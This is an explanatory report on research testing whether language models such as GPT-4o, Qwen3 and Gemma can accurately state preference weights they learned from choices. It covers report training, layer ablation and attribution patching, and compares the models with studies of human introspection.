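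Some participants could also correct what the method inferred from their choices. For instance, if someone picked an action film, the method might infer that they love action, and they could change this to "indifferent". When participants could choose from five levels like these, accuracy rose by a further 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for movies. When they could only accept or remove each inference, it rose by 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve for movies. The learning curves suggest that feedback helps most when participants have made few choices, and that its advantage disappears as they make more.

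This kind of prior covers what sort of thing people care about, such as emotional depth, but not whether a particular person likes emotional films. Plunkett and colleagues' prompts provide the same kind of information by listing the five attributes.

Real people are poor subjects for this test because common sense helps predict their choices. Guessed weights predicted 56.5% of the American car buyers' choices, so if a model trained on those choices reached 60%, most of its accuracy could come from common sense it had before training. Researchers would have to subtract the model's accuracy before training, and even then the remaining gain might only reflect more consistent use of that common sense.

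The two-predictor regression doesn't solve this. Nobody knows real buyers' target weights, so researchers would have to estimate them too, and those weights would probably resemble the native ones. If the two lists had a correlation of 0.9, researchers would need about five times as many weights to separate their effects as precisely as they could with unrelated lists.

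## Asking a model to state its weights

Preference training teaches a model to answer with a letter. A question about Jason Bourne's weights calls for five signed numbers, and none of the training examples contains anything like them. A network could store Bourne's preferences in a form that affects only its choice between A and B. It would then choose vacuums well but be unable to report the weights accurately. An accurate report is therefore evidence that the model can use what it learned about Bourne in a task it wasn't trained on, which choice fit can't show.

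Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether models can report a simpler trait, their attitude to risk, in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). According to Plunkett and colleagues, who adapted the method, the models were fine-tuned on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour and then asked about their own tendencies, in prompts that gave no clue to the training. Models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. The examples showed only behaviour, so the models couldn't have copied the description from them.

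An attitude to risk is a single fact with two main possibilities, so a guess has a good chance of being right. Bourne's preferences are harder to guess, because the model has to state that he likes noise, dislikes suction and cares far more about filtration than about dirt capacity. It then has to do the same for 99 other characters.

### The report prompt

Plunkett and colleagues kept the character and the two options from the choice prompt and changed only the instruction. The model had to state, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily it weighted each of the five attributes in making its decision, without revealing the decision. They wanted the model to be able to decide, but not to infer its weights from its own answer.

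They asked ten times per character, each time in a fresh conversation, dropped any answer that left out or invented an attribute, and averaged the rest. Atkinson and colleagues average 24 answers. If single answers about the same character correlate at r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is the general form of the split-half correction. With r = 0.5, ten answers give 0.91. Averaging therefore removes most of the variation between prompts, but it can't remove a mistake that every answer shares.

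The wording of the prompt could cause such a mistake, because it doesn't define what a negative number means. A model that has learned that a character hates noise could report −80, or +80 because noise mattered a great deal. In their study of people, Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about size and direction separately, but their first participants still found the questions about direction confusing.

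### Report accuracy and report training

After preference training alone, report accuracy was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, far above what the starting models could guess. The reports are still rough. Predictions of GPT-4o's learned weights based on its reports would typically be off by 49 points on the scale of the original random draw, compared with 58 for guessing zero every time.

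Report accuracy at this level doesn't require any information about the sizes of the weights. A model that gave every attribute a weight of the same size, and stated the right direction for four in five, would score about 0.52. Correlating absolute values, as suggested earlier for the choices, would show whether the reports contain any information about size.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of correct reports. Each example paired the report prompt for one character with that character's weights. The researchers trained the models on one example for each of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. With three passes and one example per update, report training took 150 updates, a tenth as many as preference training.

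| Report accuracy | GPT-4o, before report training | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o mini, before | GPT-4o mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| New characters, native weights | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The first row gives the results for characters left out of report training. Across the two models, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.16 to 0.29.

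An example about Macbeth contains no information about Bourne's weights, so the information the model used to describe Bourne better must already have been in the network after preference training. The original 0.54 and 0.50 therefore understated how much the models had learned in a form they could put into words.

It is less clear what the 50 examples taught. The models may have learned only how to use the scale, including what a minus sign means. An easy check would be to count how many reported directions were wrong before and after report training.

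The second row of the table counts against another possible explanation, that the models learned to leave common sense out of their answers. This explanation would fit the rise in accuracy. If each early report was an equal mix of what the model had learned and what an ordinary buyer would want, and report training removed the ordinary buyer's preferences, accuracy would rise from about 0.53 to 0.75, almost exactly as it did for GPT-4o mini. But the models should then have become worse at describing tastes that really do come from common sense, and they became better.

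### Why the target weights were the right answers

Report training used the target weights as the correct answers, although the learned weights would have described more accurately how each model chose. Plunkett and colleagues used the targets because they didn't want the training to succeed merely by teaching models to report where their learned weights differed from the targets.

If those departures lean towards common sense, as Vera's do for floor area and price, a model trained with the learned weights as answers could improve its accuracy by shifting every report slightly towards common sense. This would also work for characters left out of report training, so accuracy would rise without any gain in self-knowledge. Training with the random target weights as answers would not reward this shift.

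The drawback of report training is that it teaches a slightly wrong self-description, because the models' choices don't match the target weights exactly. A model that stated the targets perfectly would have a report accuracy equal to its choice fit, which is 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The observed accuracies of 0.74 and 0.75 are therefore better than they would seem in comparison with a perfect score of 1.

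### Purchases without preference training

The second row of the table covers the 100 new characters whose tastes never appeared in training. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the native weights from 100 choices per character, and this time gave the models report training on all 100 original characters. The 95% interval for the improvement across the two models is 0.21 to 0.35.

No one had trained the models to have these preferences, so report training must have taught them something that applies beyond the weights from preference training. A better grasp of the scale would be enough to explain this, since the sign of the price weight matters as much when Jean Valjean chooses a breakfast cereal as when Macbeth chooses a condo.

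This result is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for trained preferences. When GPT-4o chooses cereal for Valjean, it relies on ideas about cereal and poverty that other language models share, so another model might describe GPT-4o's weights just as well without any information about GPT-4o. Bourne's weights are random, so a model that hasn't seen the choices would have no basis for predicting them. Asking GPT-4o mini to predict GPT-4o's weights, and the reverse, would show how much of the 0.71 another model could match.

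### Reports can lag behind choices

The experiments with GPT-4o measured the model's reports of its weights at the end of each stage of training. Atkinson and colleagues, who did no report training, measured reports throughout training and found that a model's reports can become less accurate while its choices improve.

Most of the Qwen3 models began with reports that were more accurate than chance, probably because of common sense, but their report accuracy fell as they learned the random weights. This could happen even if the reports didn't change. Suppose a model keeps describing an ordinary buyer, and its report accuracy starts at 0.50. That accuracy will fall to about 0.35 when the model's choices are half common sense and half the new weights, to 0.16 when they are one quarter common sense, and to near zero when they no longer reflect common sense.

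In the comparison of model sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover. In the run with tuned settings, its report accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.83 between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, while its choice fit improved only modestly. Both checkpoints come from one run on one kind of example, and the model was trained only on choices. So its ability to report its weights emerged from more training on choices, long after its choices were good.

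The smaller models ended up choosing nearly as well as the largest one but could not describe how they did it. A poor report is therefore no evidence that a model failed to learn the weights, though an accurate report of random weights is good evidence that it learned them.

The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models even ended with clearly negative report accuracy. Reports that contained no information about the learned weights would average zero, and leftover common sense could only raise that average. A reliably negative score therefore means that the reports contain information about the weights, but with the directions reversed. Luck could explain a small negative score, because the researchers tested all the model sizes on the same 32 characters and an unlucky set would affect them together. But such luck typically shifts scores by 0.09, so it couldn't explain a score much below −0.2.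 Atkinson and colleagues regard the negative scores as unexplained and tentatively suggest that they depend on where in the network the weights end up.

The delay seems to be specific to Qwen3 or to particular training settings. When the researchers trained two sizes of Gemma-4 with 15 combinations of settings, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model reached both a choice fit of at least 0.9 and a report accuracy of at least 0.8. The two measures rose together in those runs. All the other runs with good choices had a report accuracy of 0.3 or less. So a large model doesn't guarantee good reports, and neither do settings that produce good choices.

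Written reasoning also affects report accuracy. When Atkinson and colleagues tested 19 checkpoints of the Qwen3 run with reasoning switched on, accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout, with no early collapse. Perhaps the model had already learned the weights in a usable form but needed several steps to put them into words. It could, for example, imagine a few choices for Bourne and infer his weights from them.

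But reasoning may also have affected the choices. If an early checkpoint used common-sense reasoning both to choose and to report its weights, the choices and weights would match without the model having learned anything about Bourne. Comparing the early reports with the target weights would distinguish these explanations, since reports based only on common sense would match the targets poorly. The results come from a single run without error bars, so it would be worth repeating the test before relying on either explanation.

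### How well people report their weights

It is tempting to compare these scores with what people can do. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, each person made 100 choices and then reported how much each of the nine attributes had mattered. They had been asked to notice how they chose, but didn't know that they would have to report it. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. (Plunkett and colleagues give about 0.80 as the highest figure for people, which is slightly too low.)

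The models' scores of 0.74 and 0.75 pool all the characters, while the human figures average one correlation per person, so they are not directly comparable. The pooled figures for people, 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52, are closer to the models' scores. About half of the people choosing homes also had an easy task, because they used only one attribute and could score almost 1 by naming it. Without them, the averages per person for homes fall to 0.75 and 0.82. People still did much better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44, with only three guessing as high as 0.80.

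That pessimism comes partly from a famous review, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of its studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

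The most useful part of the review for understanding language models is the control group in an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, then asked the women how much each fact had influenced their ratings. The control group, separate observers who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would influence a person.

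| Rating | Correlation of the readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of the readers' reports with the observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups probably relied on the common belief that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation.

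Plunkett and colleagues' starting models play much the same role as those observers. The trained models' reports were far more accurate than the starting models' guesses, so the trained models meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard.

Morris and colleagues set a harder test by showing observers all of another person's choices and paying them for accurate answers. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. The people who had made the choices still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. This advantage could come from introspection or from other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices. The researchers think such knowledge is unlikely to explain all of it, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies weren't more accurate.

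People may also get better at reporting their weights with practice. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training people to attend to their own thinking, then testing whether their reported weights better match their choices. This would roughly parallel report training, except that people would practise paying attention without seeing the correct answers.

### Reading a live process or recalling a stored fact

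Suppose Bourne's model accurately reports that he likes noise. The report may depend on the same process that the model uses to weigh noise when choosing vacuums. Alternatively, preference training may have given the network a process for choosing noisy vacuums and, separately, a stored fact that Bourne likes noise. The report would then be accurate even though the choice process played no part in producing it. Researchers call this causal bypassing, because training leads to the report without going through the process that the report describes.

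The difference matters if the choice process later changes. If someone could alter the network so that Bourne's model stopped favouring noisy vacuums, without changing anything else, a report based on a live reading would change too, but one based on a stored fact would stay the same and be wrong. Stored facts also can't cover situations that never came up in training.

Plunkett and colleagues use the term "introspection training" for what this report calls report training, because the prompt tells the model to introspect. They say they don't know whether the model actually does.

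When Qwen3's report accuracy fell early on, the model's choices had already changed to follow the random weights, but its reports did not yet match them. If the model had been reading its reports off the choice process, they should have changed at the same time. So without written reasoning, the early reports cannot have been live readings of that process. The accurate reports at checkpoint 3000 could be either live readings or stored facts that took longer to form.

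A model's mistakes offer another clue. Vera's model has a learned floor weight of −25 instead of the correct −40. If its reports depend on the choice process, they should contain the same mistake, whereas a separately stored fact might be wrong in a different way. Researchers could fit

reported weight = a × target weight + b × learned weight + c × native weight + error

over all the characters. A value of b well above zero would mean that the reports share the choices' mistakes, beyond any that come from common sense. Unfortunately this can't settle the matter, because a few misleading training examples could cause the same mistake in the choice process and in a stored fact. Settling it would require changing the choice process directly and watching the reports.

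Nobody stated Bourne's random weights to the model, so if it can report them after preference training alone, it must have learned something about them from his choices. This holds whether or not causal bypassing occurs, because bypassing affects only the further claim that the model observes itself choosing.

### The demand for privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same or less computation. They were responding to Comşa and Shanahan's looser definition, which required only an accurate description causally linked to the state it describes. In their counterexample, someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, but she learned of it from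 an instrument that anyone could read.

They tested the idea on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's text is. Four models, including GPT-4o, wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. When told to write a crazy sentence, they nearly always answered "high", and when told to write a factual one, "low", whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same text.

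Sampling temperature may be an unfairly hard case, since it is applied after the network has computed its outputs and the network has no direct access to it. Attribute weights, by contrast, affect the network's own calculations. In an earlier study that Plunkett and colleagues build on, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned to predict their own answers predicted them better than other models could. But a model can predict its answer by working it out, which doesn't require information about why it would give that answer.

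Song and colleagues' standard is hard to meet for weights. An outsider can ask the model for ten choices, which require less output than ten reports because each is a single letter. Averaging the differences between the chosen and rejected options, as in the earlier rough calculation, would then recover the learned weights with a correlation of about 0.77. After a correction for measurement error, GPT-4o's averaged reports reach about 0.57 before report training and 0.79 afterwards. The outsider's estimate is therefore much better than the reports before training and about as good afterwards. A single report might compare more favourably with a single choice, which reveals very little about five weights, but Plunkett and colleagues give results only for the averages.

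This standard is sensible for deciding whether to ask a model about itself or test it, but it is less useful for deciding what the model has learned. An outsider who sees enough of the model's choices can always estimate the weights accurately, and that doesn't make the model's own report less informative about what is in the network.

### Whether behaviour can ever settle it

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, published in May 2026, goes further and argues that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so answering a question about one of them need not involve any special process. For example, a model uses an internal state to label a film review as negative, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. Introspection in the strong sense would be a second process that takes the first one as its input, and only evidence from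 inside the network could show that the two are distinct.

The critique's experiments concern other kinds of self-report. In one, models had to detect whether researchers had added a concept directly to their internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B could often tell these trials from ordinary ones, an ability that had looked like evidence of introspection in an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude models. But the two models couldn't reliably tell them from trials in which a prompt told them to be obsessed with the concept, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

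In the other experiment, models saw example sentences with labels computed from their own internal activity, and then had to label new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the new sentence did about as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

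The random weights in preference training protect against that second problem, since the word "noise" doesn't indicate whether Bourne likes it. But the critique's argument about separate processes still applies. A stored list of Bourne's preferences could produce both his choices and the reports, just as stored knowledge of France lets a model both name the capital and plan a trip.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also sets fine-tuned models aside, because fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task instead of developing a general ability. This is a fair worry about report training, but the improvement for new characters partly answers it, since any new mechanism must at least work for purchases outside the training data. The worry doesn't apply to the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models, which had no training in reporting.

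Atkinson and colleagues agree that behaviour can't settle the question, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and caused by the process they describe. They therefore looked inside the network for parts used for both choosing and reporting. Shared parts would be evidence against the model storing two separate copies of Bourne's tastes, and so against causal bypassing. They would not meet the critique's requirement for a distinct process that monitors the first. A model that uses one set of stored weights for both tasks could have excellent grounds for its reports without monitoring anything.

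## Where the network stores the weights

If a model uses one stored set of preference weights both to choose for Jason Bourne and to describe his tastes, disturbing that part of the network should affect both tasks. If it stores two separate copies, it should be possible to disturb one without affecting the other. Atkinson and colleagues tested which is true by removing, freezing and gradually switching on parts of their trained adapters.

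### Same choices, different storage

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B. At each token, a layer takes a long list of numbers, adds something to it and passes the result to the next layer. A preference that first appears in layer 50 can still change the answer, but it can't affect layer 40, which has already run. It can reach the early layers only through text, because the model processes each word it has written starting from the first layer.

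Two models could therefore make the same choices for Bourne but store his tastes in different places. One might attach them to his name as soon as it processes the name, and the other might look them up just before it answers. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found that models do both with facts. They fine-tuned four models on made-up film credits, then ran the starting model with the fine-tuned parameters switched in at only some of the words. Using them at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of what the model had learned, while using them everywhere except those two positions restored almost nothing. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough.

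Tastes attached to Bourne's name should be easier to report, because they are available for any question about him.

### Removing the adapter layer by layer

The adapter contains everything that Qwen3 learned in preference training. For an input x, it changes the output of an original matrix W from Wx to

(W + cBA)x

where A and B are the two thin trained matrices and c is a fixed scale. Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Here it means setting BA to zero in a block of layers, which then work as they did before training.

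Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from all layers between the first layer and a boundary, and moved the boundary through the network. They then repeated this starting from the last layer. At each step, they correlated the target weights with the learned weights and with the reported weights. On each curve of correlation against boundary position, they marked the layer where the correlation was halfway between its two end values.

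The researchers compared two checkpoints from the same Qwen3-32B run: an early one that chose well but reported badly, and a late one that did both well. The halfway points came 5 to 6 layers earlier in the checkpoint that reported accurately. The researchers speculate that reports become accurate once the weights are in layers early enough for the network to use them with its existing machinery for putting things into words.

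The version of Gemma-4 31B that reports its preferences accurately also stores them relatively early in the network. This helps confirm the pattern because one comparison used adapters from separate training runs, so the accurate reporter there wasn't just an older version of the inaccurate one.

Ablation shows which layers the model depends on, but not necessarily where it stores the weights. Removing the adapter from layer 30 might delete Bourne's preference for noise, or a step that carries this preference to the token where the model answers. An earlier halfway point also doesn't prove that anything moved, because a second copy could have formed in earlier layers while the later one remained.

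(Looking for the layers that training changed most would be easier but less reliable. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were not necessarily the ones that mattered most to the output.)

### Forcing the weights into early layers

Freezing layers is a stronger test because it controls where a model can store what it learns. Atkinson and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that had not learned to report accurately when they trained every layer. They attached adapters to only some of the layers and froze the rest.

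| Layers with adapters | Report accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much better than with later layers included |
| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |
| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |

The models restricted to the first 10 or more layers still learned to choose, with a choice fit of at least 0.75. So the model could learn to report its weights, but when the late layers were available, training led to a solution that didn't support good reports.

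One objection is that a smaller adapter might simply generalise better. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the output of a function with a meaningless name, then tested whether it could say what the function was. For 3x + 2, a model with adapters in every layer almost always failed, while one with an adapter in a single early layer often succeeded. The researchers suspect that small adapters do well because they overfit less.

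This objection doesn't hold for Qwen3-14B, as the last two rows of the table show. An adapter on the last 10 layers has the same number of trainable parameters as one on the first 10, but its reports are no better than chance, so location must matter as well as size.

### A possible reason for reversed reports

Atkinson and colleagues also used the freezing results to tentatively explain the negative report accuracy of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern when its late layers were trainable. In that case, it may learn two versions of the preferences, one in its early layers that supports accurate reports and one in its late layers that doesn't. The smaller models may learn only the late version.

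This would explain why the smaller models report badly, but not why their reports are reversed. If the reporting machinery can't reach a late version of the weights, accuracy should be about zero, as it was when only the last 20 layers or fewer were trainable. Accuracy became negative when training could also change layers in the first half, so the reversal may depend on early and late layers working together. For example, an early layer might store a weight with its sign flipped and a late layer might flip it back just before the choice, which would make the choices right but the reports backwards. Nobody has tested this, but an easy check would be to remove only the late part of such an adapter, which should reverse the model's choices.

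### Crediting each part of the adapter

In their main test, Atkinson and colleagues examined whether the same parts of an adapter drive a model's choices and its reports. The direct way to measure a part's importance is to replace its activity with its activity from another run and see how the output changes. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, this takes a separate run for every part. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the rates at which the output would change if each part's contribution grew slightly.

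The researchers trained the small single-character adapters in pairs, one on each of the two frozen Qwen3-32B checkpoints, with the same character, training data, settings and starting values. They kept 32 pairs in which both models had a choice fit of at least 0.9, but report accuracy was above 0.9 on the late checkpoint and below 0.3 on the early one.

They then turned each small adapter up from off (β = 0) to full strength (β = 1). At each setting they calculated a loss, L(β), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those it gives with the adapter fully on. For a choice, the loss covers the letter. For a report, it covers the digits and signs of the five stated numbers. The credit for part s of the adapter is

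aₛ = (1/K) Σₖ δₛ(βₖ) × gₛ(βₖ), with βₖ = (k − ½)/K

Here δₛ is what the part would add to the network at full strength, gₛ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that part's contribution, and K is the number of settings, which is seven here. The researchers add up the credits over all the tokens in a prompt and average the totals over 50 prompts for each task.

Suppose an adapter has three parts that add 6, 3 and 1 to some output, and the loss is the squared distance from the full total of 10. At setting β the output is 10β, so every part has the gradient −20(1 − β), which averages −10 between off and fully on. The three credits are −60, −30 and −10. They add up to −100, exactly the drop in loss from 100 to 0, and each part gets its fair share. (Negative credit means that a part brought the output closer to its final value.)

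The gradient needs to be taken at several adapter settings. With the adapter fully on, the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so a single measurement there would show no effect for any part. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the general problem that a gradient taken where the loss is flat underestimates even an important part's effect.

The last step compares an adapter's credits for choices with its credits for reports. The researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists of credits, which they call attribution similarity. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Credits of 6, 3 and 1 for choices and 5, 4 and 1 for reports give 0.98. If the third part received most of the credit for choices, with credits of 1, 1 and 8, the similarity would fall to 0.32.

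The researchers can carry out these steps without understanding the model's reports, so the method would work equally well if the model gave its weights in a code or language they couldn't read.

### Results from the 32 pairs

| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
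| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

The difference in average similarity was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). It was 0.21 for ten pairs chosen at random without the requirements for choice fit and report accuracy, so those requirements don't explain the result.

Reports depend most on layer 38 in both accurate and inaccurate reporters, but in the inaccurate ones the small adapter has most of its effect on choices 11 layers later. If layer 38 is where the model picks up preferences to report, most of what drives those choices arrives too late. This might also explain why the early checkpoints reported much better when they could reason in writing, since writing out its thoughts lets a model feed a late result back in at the first layer.

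Credits are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by their credit for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The score was the share of the full adapter's effect that came back:

share recovered = 1 − D(full, partial) / D(full, none)

D is the same distance between probabilities as in the loss. Accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as inaccurate ones to recover a given share. For instance, the matrices that mattered most for choosing Bourne's vacuums would also restore much of the adapter's effect on the report of his weights.

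Accurate reporters also recovered more when the researchers picked the matrices at random. The researchers see this as a further sign of sharing, but the accurate reporters' adapters could also spread each task over more matrices, so that any small set of them recovers something. Ranking and testing the matrices on the same task would help separate the two explanations. If accurate reporters still needed far fewer matrices in that test, part of their advantage would not come from sharing.

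### How much weight the results can bear

Attribution similarity isn't reliable enough to judge a single model. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. With a cut-off at 0.2, the test would misclassify about 30% of the accurate reporters and 12% of the inaccurate ones.

A more serious problem is that all 32 accurate reporters share one frozen checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones share another. The confidence interval allows for variation between characters but not between training runs. Anything else that changed between checkpoints 1000 and 3000 could have caused the difference in similarity.

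Comparing characters within one model avoids this problem. Atkinson and colleagues calculated attribution similarity for each of the 100 original characters at checkpoint 1000, where reports were poor on average but varied a lot. Characters with higher similarity had more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The true relationship is probably stronger, because each character's report accuracy is measured by a correlation over five attributes, which is very noisy. Even so, this weak correlation makes it hard to accept their statement that high similarity is sufficient evidence of an accurate report.

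The difference between the groups also depended on the number of settings. It was 0.06 with one setting, 0.10 with three and 0.31 with four, then fell to 0.26 with seven. It is clearly above zero with four or more settings, but its exact size is uncertain. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats the error in such gradient-based estimates as an open problem, so the switching experiment is better evidence of sharing than the cosines.

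It is also unknown whether the result holds beyond linear preferences over five attributes, or in models trained without adapters. Nobody has explained why longer training favours earlier layers. Preference training does not reward a model for good reports, so the shift towards earlier layers must either help the model make choices or be a side effect of something that does.

### Other preferences, trained and native

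Attitudes to risk are much simpler than Bourne's weights, and a network can learn them through small changes. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe options and found that an adapter in one layer, anywhere from about layer 20 to 30, worked as well as adapters in every layer. The single adapter added almost the same list of numbers, a steering vector, at every token. The words closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got equally good self-descriptions from Gemma-2-9B with the smallest possible adapter on one matrix in layer 19, although they chose that layer because it gave the best results.

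Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the starting model already has a representation of caution that many of its abilities use, and that training only has to strengthen it. Choices and self-descriptions would then share this representation from the beginning. This can't fully explain how the model learns Bourne's weights, because a general push towards caution, or towards anything else, would affect all 100 characters alike. Training has to connect his particular weights to his name or to vacuums. It might still build on existing ideas such as "likes" and "dislikes", which would make the directions of the weights easier to report than their sizes.

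Untrained models seem to share much less. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but never clearly changed how they played two gambling games. Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game did the reverse. Combining the two kinds made a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the opposite, in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

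This is a good reason not to assume that a model's reports and choices have a common source just because they match. But the contrast with Qwen3-32B is less sharp than it looks, because the questionnaires covered personality and everyday risks rather than the games, whereas Bourne's model describes the very choices it makes. A vector built from one game also kept only 7% of its effect on the other. If risk-taking in a card game is that separate from risk-taking with a balloon, it isn't surprising that it's also separate from questionnaire answers.

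Native preferences can still have a clear location. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma-3-27B's internal activity that predicts which of two tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, the model will pick. Adding this direction to the activity on one task's words and subtracting it from the activity on the other's moved the first task's chance of selection from about 1% to 99%. The effect was strongest at layer 23, but activity at layer 32 predicted preferences best. Because a preference can be easiest to read at a later layer than the one where it most influences the choice, experiments that change the network's activity are more informative here than ones that only read it.

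For preferences learned from human ratings, the evidence is thin. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) points to layer 8 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, based on 80 pairs of answers. The regression behind that result unexpectedly linked more change in layer 8 to a smaller improvement.

### Shared parts and stored facts

Plunkett and colleagues could not rule out causal bypassing in GPT-4o, in which the model learns to choose and to report separately. The Qwen3 results make entirely separate learning less likely, at least in the models that report accurately. If the two tasks were learned independently, switching on the matrices that matter for one should do little to improve the other.

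But the shared part could still be a stored list of Bourne's weights, perhaps around layer 38. A report read from that list might not reflect how later layers use it. For example, if those layers didn't use dirt capacity whenever two vacuums were equally noisy, the report would include the stored weight for dirt capacity but not the exception.

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett write that the only general remedy they know of is to change an internal state in a way that could produce a correct report only through that state.

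Switching whole matrices on and off isn't that precise. A more precise experiment would first reverse Bourne's noise weight at layer 38 and leave the other four alone. If his choices and his reported noise weight both reversed, both would have to depend on that stored weight, not just on some general skill. The researchers could then leave the stored weights intact and change the later layers that apply them, for example so that noise no longer affected the choice. The reported noise weight would then be zero only if the report depended on the choosing itself.

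## Learning weights from choices shown in a prompt

Suppose a travel website pastes Vera's last five bookings into a prompt and asks a language model what she would book next. The model has to infer her preference weights and apply them within one conversation.

A model that learns from choices in a prompt has much less data than a model in preference training. GPT-4o trained on 50 choices per character, in three passes, and Qwen3 trained on hundreds. By the formula from the section on common sense, with the same values (σ = 1 and i = 0.3), about 6% of the prior remains after 50 choices, but 40% remains after five. Even an ideal learner should therefore lean quite heavily on common sense after five bookings, and a learner with an overconfident prior will hardly move from it.

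Prompting tends to work better than fine-tuning only when examples are scarce. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 examples, Gemma 2 9B answered 57.1% of new questions correctly when the examples were in the prompt and 52.8% after fine-tuning on them. With about 150 examples, fine-tuning reached 69.7%, while prompting stayed at 56.6%. Fine-tuning the model on prompts that already contained examples was the most accurate in both cases.

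### Reversed labels

Researchers first tested whether examples in a prompt can overcome a model's expectations by reversing the examples' labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts in which, for instance, every positive film review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive", with 16 examples of each kind. The models then labelled new texts, and the researchers scored their answers against the true labels, so a model that had learned the reversal would score close to zero.

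Averaged over several tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversal more than three quarters of the time. Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override expectations emerges with scale. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Training models to follow instructions also made them less likely to follow reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below 50%.

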